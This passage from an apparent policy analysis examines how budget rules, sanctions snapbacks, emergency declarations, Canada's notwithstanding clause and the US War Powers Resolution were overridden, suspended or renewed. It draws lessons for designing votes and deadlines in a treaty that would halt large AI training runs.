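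The reversed vote worked as written, but it made the Commission's lenient recommendation hard to overturn, because a government that wanted Spain to pay would have needed a qualified majority to change it. The rule had in effect moved the decision from the governments, which had let France and Germany off in 2003, to the Commission, which then came under the same pressure. The Commission had already given France extra time to reduce its deficit, and when its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, was asked why in 2016, he said it was because it was France.

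Governments could also defend the outcome more easily than in 2003, since they could point out that the Commission had proposed the zero fines. In a reversed vote on an AI halt, the evaluators or the agency would take the Commission's role. If they can recommend a halt of zero days, that recommendation would be as hard to reject as a recommendation to halt.

The United Nations Security Council applied a stronger form of reversed voting to Iran. Resolution 2231 of 2015 ended earlier UN sanctions as part of an agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Under a procedure diplomats called the snapback, any state taking part in the agreement could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Because each of the five permanent members could veto that resolution, a permanent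 member that had given notice could guarantee the return of sanctions even if the other 14 members objected.

Opponents responded by disputing who could start the process. The veto protected the result only if members accepted that the process had been validly started. The United States left the agreement in 2018 but gave notice in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members rejected this, and the Council took no further action. The United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but most other governments ignored it.

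Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the agreement, gave notice on 28 August 2025. Before and after the notice, they offered Iran a delay if it resumed talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium, so the parties bargained over the notice rather than over a vote to override it. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The resolution received four of the nine votes it needed, so no veto was necessary. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time. Russia and China called the notice invalid and refused to recognise the result.

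The snapback is the clearest case here of an automatic measure surviving a serious attempt to stop it. But the three governments had waited for years while Iran exceeded the agreed limits on enrichment, and they acted only weeks before the power expired in October. An AI treaty could copy the design by letting any one state declare the trigger and named states veto any resolution to lift the halt. This would make the halt very hard to override, but it would also give states a strong reason to hesitate before declaring the trigger, since the state that did so would alone be blamed for starting a halt that the rest of the council could not end.

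### Voting against an increase without stopping it

In 2011, Congress used a reversed vote to spread the blame for raising the federal debt limit, which caps how much the US government may borrow. Raising the limit is unpopular, but refusing to raise it could force the government to default on its debts. The Budget Control Act let President Barack Obama raise the limit in three steps by a total of $2.1 trillion. Congress could block the second and third steps by passing a resolution of disapproval, but the president could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

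The House voted to disapprove the second step in September 2011, 232 to 186, and the third in January 2012, 239 to 176. The Senate declined to consider the matter both times, and the limit rose. House members could tell voters they had opposed more borrowing, with almost no risk of causing a default. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, had proposed the procedure in a form that left the president responsible for each increase. Congress used a similar procedure in 2013, again without blocking anything.

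This closely fits Weaver's theory of blame avoidance. Legislators got the outcome most of them considered necessary while being on record as voting against it. The blame experiments also support the theory, since voters who opposed an unfair split lost very few points even when the split went ahead.

An AI treaty could reproduce the arrangement by letting the director-general lift a halt unless two thirds of the council objected. Nine of the 15 states could then vote against the override without blocking it. After an accident, these nine could say that they had opposed it, but some might have voted the other way if their votes had counted, so the voting record would no longer show who had wanted the halt to continue. Under an ordinary supermajority override, ten states would have had to vote to lift the halt.

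### Who holds the deciding votes, and who never asks

In these records, the share of votes an override required does not reliably predict whether it passed. Cancelling the PAYGO cuts in 2025 required 60% of the Senate, and Congress cancelled them. New York's school overrides require 60% of voters, and few districts get one. The people whose consent was needed had different incentives. A voter who rejects a school override pays less tax, whereas a Democratic senator who rejected the PAYGO clause would have helped to bring about cuts to Medicare. A supermajority requirement restrains an AI council most when the states whose votes are needed to reach the threshold are willing to let the halt continue.

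The New York results also allow a rough estimate of the 60% threshold's effect. NYSUT's *95.7 Percent Passage Rate for School Budgets 2026* (2026), a fact sheet from a teachers' union, lists 26 successful overrides and 14 failures at the first vote, with the share of yes votes in each failure. Six of the 14 failures had a majority but less than 60%, so the higher threshold directly stopped six budgets out of 674. With a simple majority, 32 of the 40 override attempts would have passed instead of 26.

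Its indirect effect is probably larger. That year 352 districts, more than half, planned to raise exactly the maximum the cap allowed without a 60% vote, according to figures from the Empire Center, a think tank, reported in the Observer's *Randolph budget defeated, other plans pass* (2026). Some would presumably have asked for more if a simple majority had been enough. Nobody knows how many, because a district that decides not to ask leaves no record of the amount it wanted.

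The override rate therefore depends heavily on the denominator. In 2026, voters approved 26 of the 40 overrides that districts requested, or 65%. As a share of all 674 districts, the rate was about 4%. If the cap constrained only the 352 districts exactly at it and the 40 that asked to exceed it, the rate was 7% (26 of 392). For an AI halt, someone could truthfully report any of these three rates, and the choice could make a council appear to approve requests routinely or hardly ever.

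Districts that seek an override are not typical either. In 2026, only 2.4% of budgets within the cap failed, compared with about a third of those above it, according to NYSSBA's *Voters approve 96% of school district budgets* (2026), a release from the state's school boards association. The difference is due partly to the higher threshold and partly to the size of the tax increases. Malatras and colleagues found that from 2012 to 2018, the average increase was 3.6% in overrides that voters approved and 4.2% in those they defeated. Boards that expected to lose badly had probably stayed within the cap, so a 65% approval rate does not mean that an average district would have a 65% chance of winning an override.

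Local governments can also raise taxes by more than 2% without an override. The cap's formula excludes some costs and lets them carry forward part of an unused allowance, as a Town of Amherst guide explains. The Comptroller calculated that 363 school districts could have raised their taxes by more than 2% in a single year while staying within the cap, and 62 of them by 4% or more. Developers under a computing limit could similarly avoid a vote by planning a run just below the limit, or by dividing one large run into several that evaluators count separately.

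## Records of time-limited suspensions

A time-limited suspension differs from an open-ended override only if it ends on time. Governments have often suspended budget rules for a limited time. Some suspensions ended roughly on schedule, but one lasted 12 years, until the legislature abolished the rule.

### Medicare's postponed pay cuts

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors according to a schedule of fees. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula, the Sustainable Growth Rate, to control this spending. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System*, the formula compared total spending on doctors with a cumulative target. Fees went up by more the next year if spending was below the target; if it was above, the formula reduced later fees until spending was back on target.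 Spending stayed within the target for a few years but then exceeded it, and in 2002 fees fell by 4.8%.

Congress did not let the formula cut fees again. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) lists 17 laws, known as patches or "doc fixes", that overrode the cuts from 2003 to March 2015. Ten of them froze fees, and the others included rises of 0.2% to 2.2%. The patches lasted from one month to two years, with an average of under nine months. Congress needed five of them to prevent cuts throughout 2010.

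The postponed cut grew because the patches left the spending target unchanged, so the formula still had to recover the accumulated spending above it. The original law limited the change in any one year to 7%, so each patch would have lengthened the recovery, eventually to more than ten years. Starting in 2006, every patch required Medicare to calculate later fees as if the patch had never existed, so all the postponed cuts would take effect at once when it expired. For example, if the formula calls for a 5% cut every year and Congress freezes a $100 fee for four years, the fee drops to about $77 in the fifth.

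Medicare's actuaries estimated the cut due in January 2012 at 27.4%, in January 2013 at 26.5% and in January 2014 at 20.1%. Members of Congress who had rejected a cut of about 5% now had to choose between another patch and a cut several times as large. An AI treaty could create the same difficulty if it added each day of suspension to the length of the halt. After four 90-day suspensions, the council would face a halt almost a year longer than the one it first suspended.

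Congress missed the deadline three times in 2010, by two days, 15 days and 25 days. The first two gaps had little effect, because Medicare is not allowed to pay an electronic claim until the 14th day after receiving it. After the third, Congress made the new patch retroactive, so doctors had reason to expect Congress to reverse any cut that took effect. A council could not make up for a lapse as easily, because a company whose training run stopped for 25 days could not get that time back. That might make the council more careful to renew a suspension before it expired.

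Abolishing the formula looked far more expensive than patching it, because budget estimates included the postponed cuts as savings that a repeal would lose. The estimated cost of freezing fees for ten years fell from $273 billion in July 2012 to $138 billion by February 2013, mainly because Medicare had spent less on doctors than expected for three years in a row. Later that year all three responsible committees approved repeal bills, one by 51 votes to 0, but Congress still passed two more patches. The committees had only recently agreed on what should replace the formula, and in January 2015 members were still divided over whether to offset the cost with savings elsewhere.

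In 2015, a new law replaced the formula with fixed yearly changes in fees, according to the American Medical Association's *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR*.

Brookings' *A primer on Medicare physician payment reform and the SGR* found that from about 2001 doctors' fees generally rose more slowly than the cost of running a practice, partly because Congress had to find savings to pay for the patches. The threatened cuts therefore limited fees even though they did not happen, much as the spending limit in Piguillem and Riboni's model reduced borrowing although legislators always waived it. The 17 laws do not show whom doctors or patients blamed. Congress put every patch in a law with other provisions, such as defence spending or a payroll tax cut, so a member who voted for a patch could point to those provisions instead.

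### The EU's general escape clause

The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact limits government deficits to 3% of GDP and public debt to 60%. Its general escape clause lets all member states depart from the normal budget requirements in a severe economic downturn. The EU activated the clause in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The suspension of the Stability and Growth Pact began because of the pandemic, but the reason for continuing it later changed. *European Commission recommends maintaining freeze on Stability and Growth Pact* (Agence Europe, 2022) reports that in May 2022 the Commission recommended continuing the suspension until the end of 2023 because of the economic uncertainty caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine. An AI council could similarly lift a halt because of a faulty test and then keep it lifted because a rival state was catching up.

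This time the suspension ended on the date the Commission had recommended. Table.Media's *Brussels announces end to suspension of debt rules* (2023) reports that in March 2023 the economics commissioner, Paolo Gentiloni, said the economy had stabilised enough to let the clause lapse, despite continuing uncertainty. The European Commission's *Fiscal policy guidance 2024* (2023) told governments almost ten months in advance that budget recommendations with specific figures would return. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission recommends a prudent fiscal policy for 2024*, the Commission issued the first of these that May, with seven months of the suspension left.

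Governments had to go back to the old rules only briefly. They were already negotiating a reform when the Commission announced the end of the suspension, and the new regulation appeared in April 2024, four months after the clause lapsed. It set each country a path for its spending over four or five years. The prospect of easier or better-fitting rules may have made governments readier to accept the deadline, though the published decisions give only economic reasons. Medicare's patches also stopped when Congress had agreed on a replacement, but Congress kept the old formula suspended until it could abolish it, whereas the EU let its suspension expire before the new rules were ready.

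### National escape clauses for defence

The new EU rules also contain an escape clause for individual countries, which the Council of the EU's *Council Recommendation allowing Spain to deviate from the maximum growth rates* (2026) describes. A government asks to exceed its spending path, the Commission assesses the request, and the Council, where the governments' ministers meet, may grant it within four weeks. The country must face exceptional circumstances outside its control that have a major impact on its public finances, and the extra spending must not endanger those finances over the medium term. The Council must set a time limit on the permission.

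In March 2025 the Commission invited all member states to use this clause together to spend more on defence. The permission covers 2025 to 2028. A country may exceed its path by the amount its defence spending has risen since 2024, measured as a share of GDP, up to 1.5% of GDP a year. Spending above that limit counts in the normal way.

Most governments have taken up the offer. The Council approved the first 15 together in July 2025, according to PAP's *EU clears Poland, 14 other states to hike defence spending*. By June 2026, when Spain joined, the total was 18, as The Brussels Times' *EU grants Spain budget leeway for defence spending amid growing threats* (2026) reports. Italy became the 19th of the EU's 27 members on 9 November 2026, so a deviation that depends on exceptional circumstances now applies to about 70% of member states. They all face the same war, so the number alone does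 not show that the Council has become careless.

Spain's case is better evidence of how lightly the Council applies the conditions. Spanish defence spending rose only from 0.9% of GDP in 2024 to 1.0% in 2025. The Council nevertheless found a major impact on public finances, relying partly on Spain's commitment to meet future NATO targets. A government can therefore help satisfy the condition by promising to spend more. The AI equivalent would be a developer justifying a suspension of the halt by citing losses on a data centre it decided to build after the halt began.

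The permitted purposes have also widened to include energy. Italy pressed the Commission to allow extra energy spending, and Reuters' *Italy to use EU budget leeway to fund energy-relief measures in 2027-2028* (2026) describes the result as a compromise. Countries may use 0.3% of GDP a year, within the unchanged 1.5% maximum, for investment in moving away from fossil fuels. Adnkronos' *Ue, ok Ecofin a flessibilità Italia per la difesa e l'energia* adds that the total for energy from 2026 to 2028 may not exceed 0.6%, that the measures must date from after 28 February 2026, and that Italy must report on them twice a year. So far only Italy and Greece use the clause for energy, according to dpa-AFX's *Italien darf mehr Schulden machen*.

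Italy's finance minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, publicly took credit for loosening a rule, although Weaver's theory would predict that ministers keep quiet about doing so. Teleborsa's *Ecofin, via libera alla clausola nazionale per l'Italia* (2026) quotes him proudly claiming the inclusion of energy as the result of an Italian battle. Taking credit is easier when voters receive the benefits now and nobody can yet see who will bear the burden. Companies freed from an AI halt would be just as visible, and a minister in a country with a large AI industry might want credit for freeing them.

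The budget adjustment comes after 2028. If Spain used its full allowance, the Commission projects that its 2028 deficit would exceed the plan by 1.1% of GDP and its debt by 1.5%. Spain would probably have to raise taxes or cut spending afterwards. The Council does not count the permitted excess against the country in its record of deviations. Italy expects to hold an election in 2027, so a future government would have to make most of the adjustment.

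When the four years end, the normal limits return without a vote. Countries may, however, continue to exceed their paths to pay for military equipment delivered after 2028 if they signed the contracts before then and stay within the 1.5%. A similar exception in an AI treaty could greatly extend a short suspension. If a company could finish any run it started during the suspension, a six-month run that began on day 89 of a 90-day suspension would end around day 269. Drafters could prevent this by allowing only runs that will finish before the suspension ends.

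None of these clauses has yet reached its end date. The general clause dealt with a shock that faded, but many governments intend to keep their defence spending high. Teleborsa reports that Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs the meetings of euro-area finance ministers, has already told governments to adapt their budgets gradually. If they don't, in 2029 they will have to choose between a large sudden adjustment and another suspension, as Congress did with Medicare.

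### Germany's yearly emergencies

Germany's constitution contains a "debt brake", adopted in 2009, that normally limits the federal government's borrowing to 0.35% of GDP, adjusted for the state of the economy. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, can exceed the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that is beyond the government's control and substantially harms public finances. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023), a majority of all the Bundestag's members, not just of those present, must vote for this and adopt a plan to repay the debt within an appropriate time.

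The Bundestag first used the exception on 25 March 2020 and authorised borrowing of about €218 billion for that year. For 2021 it authorised about €180 billion and then, in April, a further €60 billion to deal with the pandemic. The government did not need the extra money. In early 2022 a new governing coalition passed a law that moved the unused permission to borrow €60 billion into a climate fund, so that the government could borrow the money in later years without counting it towards those years' limits. The law applied retroactively to 2021, when an emergency had been in force.

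Opposition members challenged the transfer, and in November 2023 the court declared the law void. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023) gives three reasons, each of which would have been enough:

- The Bundestag had not adequately explained how the climate projects would help to overcome the pandemic.
- An emergency declaration covers only one budget year, so the government cannot store up permission to borrow and use it later.
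- The Bundestag had changed the 2021 budget after the year was over.

The court did not reject spending on climate projects as such, or decide that the emergency had been invented. It checks strictly whether an emergency exists but gives the Bundestag more freedom to choose its response and how much to borrow. That freedom narrows when an emergency has lasted for years or the Bundestag has already used the exception several times, because it must then explain in more detail why the crisis continues and whether its earlier measures worked. Each use of the exception therefore makes the next one harder to justify, which is the opposite of what one would expect if renewals became routine.

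The court took 20 months to rule on the opposition's application, though. The opposition applied in March 2022, and in November 2022 the court declined to restrict the use of the money while the case continued. A developer could start and finish a large training run in less than 20 months, and a later judgment could not undo it. A court reviewing AI suspensions would need to decide within weeks, or keep the halt in force until it had decided.

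An AI council might also have to decide what happens to permissions left unused when a suspension ends. Suppose it suspends a halt for 90 days and licenses a company to carry out five large runs, but the company carries out only three. If the other two licences remain valid, the company can use them after the halt resumes, when the reason for the suspension may no longer apply. Under the German court's approach, the unused licences would expire with the suspension.

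The governing coalition had to deal with the loss of €60 billion from its climate fund after the judgment. ZEW's *The Traffic Light Coalition Is Facing a Budgetary Mess*, a comment by the economist Friedrich Heinemann, presented this as the coalition's problem. The members who had declared the emergency in April 2021 attracted less attention. At least in this case, trying to stretch a suspension was politically riskier than adopting it.

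### Repaying the debt and changing the brake

The repayment plan is supposed to make an emergency declaration unattractive, but the payments begin late. According to DSi (2024), the institute of a German taxpayers' association, the federal government will repay its emergency debt from 2028 to 2058, and the debt from an energy fund from 2031 to 2061. A member who voted for the first declaration in 2020 would not have to find money for repayments until 2028. In the preface to its *Bemerkungen 2025 zur Haushalts- und Wirtschaftsführung des Bundes* (2025), the Federal Court of Audit warned that the start of repayments in 2028 would worsen an already difficult budget.

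A government can delay repayments even under a strict deadline. The constitution of Saxony, one of Germany's 16 states, requires the state to repay emergency loans within eight years. Rechnungshof Sachsen (2025), the state's audit office, reports that a draft law proposed repaying €114.5 million in each of 2025 and 2026, about €487 million in each of the next three years and €406 million in 2030. In the first two years, Saxony would pay only about a third of what equal instalments would require. The final date would stay the same, but a later government would have to repay most of the debt.

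In spring 2025 Germany amended the debt brake itself, partly exempting defence spending and allowing the 16 states, which previously had no regular allowance, to borrow a combined 0.35% of GDP a year. Baden-Württemberg's state audit office, the Rechnungshof, criticised the lack of any duty to repay this new debt. Its president said that governments had almost always extended such debts instead of paying them off.

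A government that can rely on permanent exemptions has less need to declare an emergency. Deutschlandfunk's *Mehr als 200 Milliarden Euro Neuverschuldung in 2027 geplant* reports that Germany plans to borrow a little over €200 billion in 2027. That is close to the €218 billion that the Bundestag authorised at the start of the pandemic. More than €118 billion of it is in the main budget, and the rest comes from special funds for infrastructure, climate policy and the armed forces. The finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, defended the plan by citing the weak economy, the energy crisis and Russia's war, which are the kinds of reasons a government might give for declaring an emergency. Counting only declared emergencies would therefore make Germany appear to have become stricter about borrowing.

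A government-appointed expert commission wants to reduce the defence exemption in stages and add transition rules for the period after an emergency, according to *Expertenkommission erwägt atmende Schuldenbremse*. Its members disagree about how fast to do this and how much debt to allow overall, and they had not agreed on a common proposal by July 2026, according to *Schuldenbremsen-Kommission* (2026).

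### Why some deadlines held

The table compares what had to happen when each suspension expired.

| Suspension | Who had to act to extend it | What returned otherwise | Burden on those who used it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare patches | Congress, by passing a law | All the postponed cuts at once | Savings elsewhere to pay for some patches | 17 patches, then repeal |
| EU general escape clause | EU institutions, after a Commission recommendation | Ordinary budget rules | No separate penalty | Ended in December 2023 |
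| EU national escape clauses | The Council, at a government's request | The normal spending path, apart from late deliveries | Budget adjustment after 2028 | In force in 19 states |
| German emergency declaration | A majority of all Bundestag members, every year | The ordinary borrowing limit | Repayment, mostly from 2028 | Exemptions widened in 2025 |

These outcomes seem to depend more on how much would change when the suspended rule returned than on the number of votes. Congress had to assemble a majority for every Medicare patch, and it did so 17 times. When the EU's general clause ended, governments had months of notice before going back to ordinary limits, whereas the end of a Medicare patch would have cut doctors' fees by a fifth or more overnight. A council would more easily accept an AI halt that returned in its original form than one that had become stricter during the suspension.

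A suspension can also create its own supporters. During a 90-day suspension, companies might hire staff, sign contracts for chips and promise customers a new model. If the same halt returned on day 91, more people would lose by it than before, and they would lobby for an extension. Limiting the number of runs or the total computing power companies may use during the suspension would keep this group small.

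It also helps if the reason for the suspension is likely to go away. Pandemics end, but European governments will still need money in 2029 for the armies they are building. In AI, evaluators can fix a faulty test within a set period. Competition from a state outside the treaty could last much longer, and a council that suspended a halt for that reason would probably face the same argument at each expiry. It might do better to decide openly whether to change the rule.

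In all four cases, much of the burden fell on other people or later governments. Doctors received smaller rises, and future finance ministers will have to repay the debt. None of these arrangements resembles the immediate penalty in Rosendorff and Milner's model.

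## Records of sunset clauses and renewal votes

When an override of an AI halt expires under a sunset clause, the halt resumes, but when the sunset applies to the halt itself, as with Finke's five-year term, the halt ends. A vote to renew can therefore keep the halt either suspended or in force, depending on which measure is expiring.

Suppose seven of the 15 states on the council want a halt, six want training to continue and two always abstain. Renewal takes eight votes. If the override has a sunset clause, the six states that want training can't extend it, so the halt returns. If the halt has the sunset clause instead, it ends even though no state has changed its position, because the seven states that want it are one vote short of extending it.

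Requiring a supermajority for renewal helps whichever side wants the measure to expire. If renewal takes ten of fifteen votes, any six states can block it, which restores the halt when an override is expiring but ends the halt when the halt itself is expiring. A drafter who copied a two-thirds requirement from an override's renewal clause to the halt's, thinking it cautious, would make the halt easier to end.

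The earlier renewal calculation assumed that the council votes each time. Under some real sunsets, one official can renew without any vote.

### Emergencies that presidents renew

A US president who declares a national emergency gains powers that Congress has written into other laws. POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, counts more than 130 such powers. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 set three limits. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress could end it at any time by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign. Congress would also consider every six months whether to end it.

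Some emergencies have lasted for decades. President Bill Clinton declared 17, and five were still in force when Joe Biden left office in January 2025, according to the journalist Becky Little. By then, presidents of both parties had renewed each of the five more than 20 times. The other 12 had ended, so renewal was not certain. In October 2019, 34 emergencies were in force, according to a Senate report cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2019).

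The sunset on a national emergency, which takes effect unless the president renews the emergency each year, can end either a halt or an override. Many long-running emergencies allow economic sanctions, which halt trade that could resume if the president let the emergency lapse. In 2019 President Donald Trump declared an emergency to fund a wall on the southern border after Congress had chosen not to pay for it, according to POGO's *Fact Sheet Reforming the National Emergencies Act*. That emergency overrode a limit on spending, which would have returned if the emergency had lapsed.

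The six-monthly reviews required by the U.S. National Emergencies Act did little to restrain presidents. The act, as reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, requires each chamber to "meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency, but doesn't require the vote itself. The emergency continues if neither chamber meets. Soren Dayton of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, told a House subcommittee that these reviews began in 2019, 43 years after the act passed. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by making an override lapse if the council misses a review.

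In 1983, Congress lost the power to end an emergency by concurrent resolution. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not use such a "legislative veto", because a measure with legal force has to go to the president, who can veto it. Congress therefore switched to joint resolutions, which meet that requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes fast-track rules that let a simple majority in each chamber bring such a resolution to a final vote.

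A president who wants to keep an emergency can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, opponents need 67 senators and 290 representatives, up from 51 and 218 before. A president with the support of 34 senators can therefore keep an emergency going even if everyone else in Congress wants to end it. Congress voted twice to end the border emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions.

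Dayton argued that the ruling broke the system. The ruling can't be the whole explanation, because by his account Congress also held no reviews in the seven years before it, although there were few emergencies to review then. Members may also have approved of many of the sanctions. Their inaction is consistent with Weaver's theory of blame avoidance, since they could criticise an emergency without voting on it, but it doesn't prove that this was their motive.

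The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026) argues that presidents now use powers meant for unforeseen crises on long-standing policy problems. The advocacy group's criticism applies better to the border wall than to sanctions on a government that has stayed hostile for 20 years, because in that case the original reason for the emergency may still hold.

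The ARTICLE ONE Act, a Senate bill, would have made an emergency expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The president would have needed a majority to keep the emergency, instead of opponents needing two thirds to end it. The bill had 18 Republican cosponsors and passed a Senate committee by voice vote in July 2019, but it never became law. In June 2026, Rep. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, was still working on a bill to change how emergencies end (Office of Rep. Chip Roy, 2026).

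Under the act, ending an emergency also doesn't undo completed actions or rights that people acquired before the end date. If an AI treaty had the same provision, a company could keep and sell a model it had trained during an override. The renewal vote would decide only whether the company could train another, so a council worried about existing models would need a separate rule on deployment.

### Canada's notwithstanding clause

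Section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, known as the notwithstanding clause, lets Parliament or a provincial legislature set aside certain rights by an ordinary majority, so that a law operates even if it violates them. The override lasts for up to five years, and the legislature can re-enact it for another five. If the legislature does nothing, the override expires but the law stays in force, and the courts can again strike it down.

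Quebec used the clause in June 2019 for Bill 21, a secularism law that bans some public officials, including teachers and police officers, from wearing religious symbols at work. Quebec renewed the override in 2024 and must decide in 2029 whether to renew it again, according to *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), an analysis by the Canadian law firm Torys.

Supporters of the five-year limit argue that it makes governments accountable. A legislature can sit for at most five years, so voters get an election before each renewal, as HeadTopics' *Supreme Court Upholds Quebec's Bill 21 and Notwithstanding Clause Use* explains. The party that had passed Bill 21 stayed in power after Quebec's 2022 election and renewed the override in 2024. Joe Ortona, chair of the English Montreal School Board, which led the court challenge, said opponents would keep the question on the ballot at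 every provincial election, according to CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law* (2026).

Critics can reply that elections offer little protection when a majority approves of restricting a minority. Civil liberties groups argued that Bill 21 discriminates especially against Muslim women who wear hijabs. If those women and their supporters are too few to threaten the government's majority, it can renew the override routinely. States voting on an AI override could face just as little pressure if most of the people at risk lived elsewhere.

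One renewal in Quebec is too little evidence to call renewal routine. The evidence that new uses of the clause have become more common is stronger. Since 2019, Saskatchewan, Alberta and Ontario have also invoked it, for laws affecting transgender youth, striking workers and political advertising, CityNews reports. The renewal decisions on these laws will be a better test of whether the deadline makes governments reconsider.

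On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of Bill 21. Six of the seven judges found that Quebec had validly used the section 33 override, according to a summary by the court's staff, *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). Three judges would have struck the law down under section 28, which guarantees Charter rights equally to men and women and can't be overridden by section 33. The majority held that section 28 only guides the interpretation of other rights. All seven rejected a requirement that members of Quebec's legislature keep their faces uncovered, because it infringed a democratic right.

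A majority of four judges held that a court may declare that a law violates Charter rights even while the override keeps the law in force. A different majority of four declined to make such a declaration about Bill 21. Justice Nicholas Kasirer wrote that a court's opinion could be useful to the public, HeadTopics reports. Quebec, Ontario, Alberta and Saskatchewan had opposed these declarations, which suggests that governments expect them to make an override harder to defend. Lawyers expect the ruling to encourage more challenges, according to *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026).

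Declarations are especially useful when a legislature uses the override before a court has ruled, as Quebec did. Otherwise, voters have to judge a renewal without knowing whether the law would have failed in court. An AI council could similarly lift a halt before the evaluators had finished their tests, and if testing then stopped, nobody would know whether the trigger would have fired. A treaty could require the evaluators to keep testing during an override and to publish their results before each renewal vote. They would have to work faster than Canada's courts, which took seven years to settle the challenge to Bill 21 and did so only after Quebec had renewed the override.

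### The 60-day limit on military action

The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 works much like an automatic AI halt. A president who sends forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are imminent, must report this to Congress within 48 hours. The president must stop using those forces 60 days after the report is submitted or due, whichever is earlier, unless Congress has declared war or authorised the operation. The operation is supposed to end even if Congress does nothing.

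The trigger depends on the word "hostilities", which the law doesn't define. A House committee wrote in its report on the resolution that the word was broader than "armed conflict" and covered a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. In 1975 the State Department proposed a much narrower definition that required American units to be exchanging fire with hostile forces. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) describes how later presidents used narrow readings to continue operations without a vote.

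| Operation | President | Why the limit supposedly did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf, 1987–88 | Reagan | Each clash was a separate incident |
| Bombing of Libya, 2011 | Obama | Limited air strikes with little danger to US forces were not hostilities |
| Strikes on Iran-backed militias, 2023–24 | Biden | The clock stopped and restarted with each set of strikes |
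| Strikes on alleged drug boats, 2025 | Trump | The crews of the boats could not endanger US personnel |
| War with Iran, 2026 | Trump | A ceasefire had ended the hostilities |

Later administrations built on what earlier ones had done. In 2011 the Obama administration cited past practice to defend its reading, and Trump's letter about Iran relied on the test of whether forces were exchanging fire. Precedent made the trigger easier to avoid here, much as it made overrides easier in the earlier model.

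The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and Trump reported it to Congress on 2 March, which made 1 May the 60-day deadline. That day he wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" because there had been no exchange of fire since a ceasefire on 7 April. But the US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and on 19 April a destroyer had fired on and disabled an Iranian ship. Just Security argues that there were hostilities even under the government's own definition. Katherine Yon Ebright, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, said in a report carried by Fortune (2026) that nothing in the law lets the 60-day clock pause or end early.

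In July Trump notified Congress that hostilities had resumed on 7 July, which started a new 60-day period, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026). In September this period also expired without authorisation. That month, Vice President JD Vance said he "wouldn't call it a war right now". Trump said he avoided the word "war" because "you are supposed to get approval", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls it a war, then a ‘military conflict.’* (2026).

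The resolution also allows a formal extension of up to 30 days if the president certifies that the troops' safety requires it while they withdraw. Trump appears not to have used it in May, according to *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026). Using it would have meant admitting that the hostilities were continuing and promising to end them, which he could avoid by declaring them already over.

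A company under an AI halt could make similar arguments. Suppose a treaty lets a developer exceed the size limit for 60 days, after which training must stop unless the council approves. The developer could pause on day 59, resume a week later and call the resumed training a new run. It could also argue that further training of an existing model is only maintenance. Drafters could prevent this by adding up the days across related runs and letting an independent evaluator decide when a run has ended. Under the War Powers Resolution, the president who ordered a military operation also decides when it has ended.

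### Does the deadline restrain presidents?

Defense One's *Why the War Powers Resolution deadline doesn’t actually constrain presidents* (2026) argues that the deadline is ineffective. Anderson disagrees in part, arguing that presidents, including Trump, have adjusted the pace and scope of operations so they could claim to comply. The April ceasefire came more than three weeks before the deadline and gave Trump his legal argument. Military and diplomatic reasons could also explain the ceasefire, so the case doesn't settle the dispute.

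Lawsuits to enforce the limit have failed so far because courts have declined to decide them. Some judges have held that if Congress doesn't confront the president, the courts should not do it instead. The Supreme Court also generally doesn't let individual legislators sue over an injury to Congress as a whole. Anderson thinks soldiers sent to fight would have a better chance, and that a 2012 Supreme Court ruling makes it harder for judges to dismiss such a case as a political question. An AI treaty could avoid much of this uncertainty by naming who may sue when training continues past a deadline and which court must hear the case.

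On 23 June 2026 the Senate passed a House resolution directing Trump to end US involvement in the Iran war, but he ignored it. CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) reports that it was the first such measure on Iran to pass both chambers. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires forces to leave if Congress directs it by concurrent resolution, but most lawyers have considered that provision unconstitutional since *Chadha*.

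Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran* reports that two similar resolutions failed in the Senate, by 49 votes to 50 in September and by 48 to 51 in November. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, supported the first and opposed the second. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* quotes him as calling the November measure "just a statement from Congress" and reports that he said he had already made that statement. A senator's vote on a measure that can't stop the war is a poor guide to how they would vote on a binding one.

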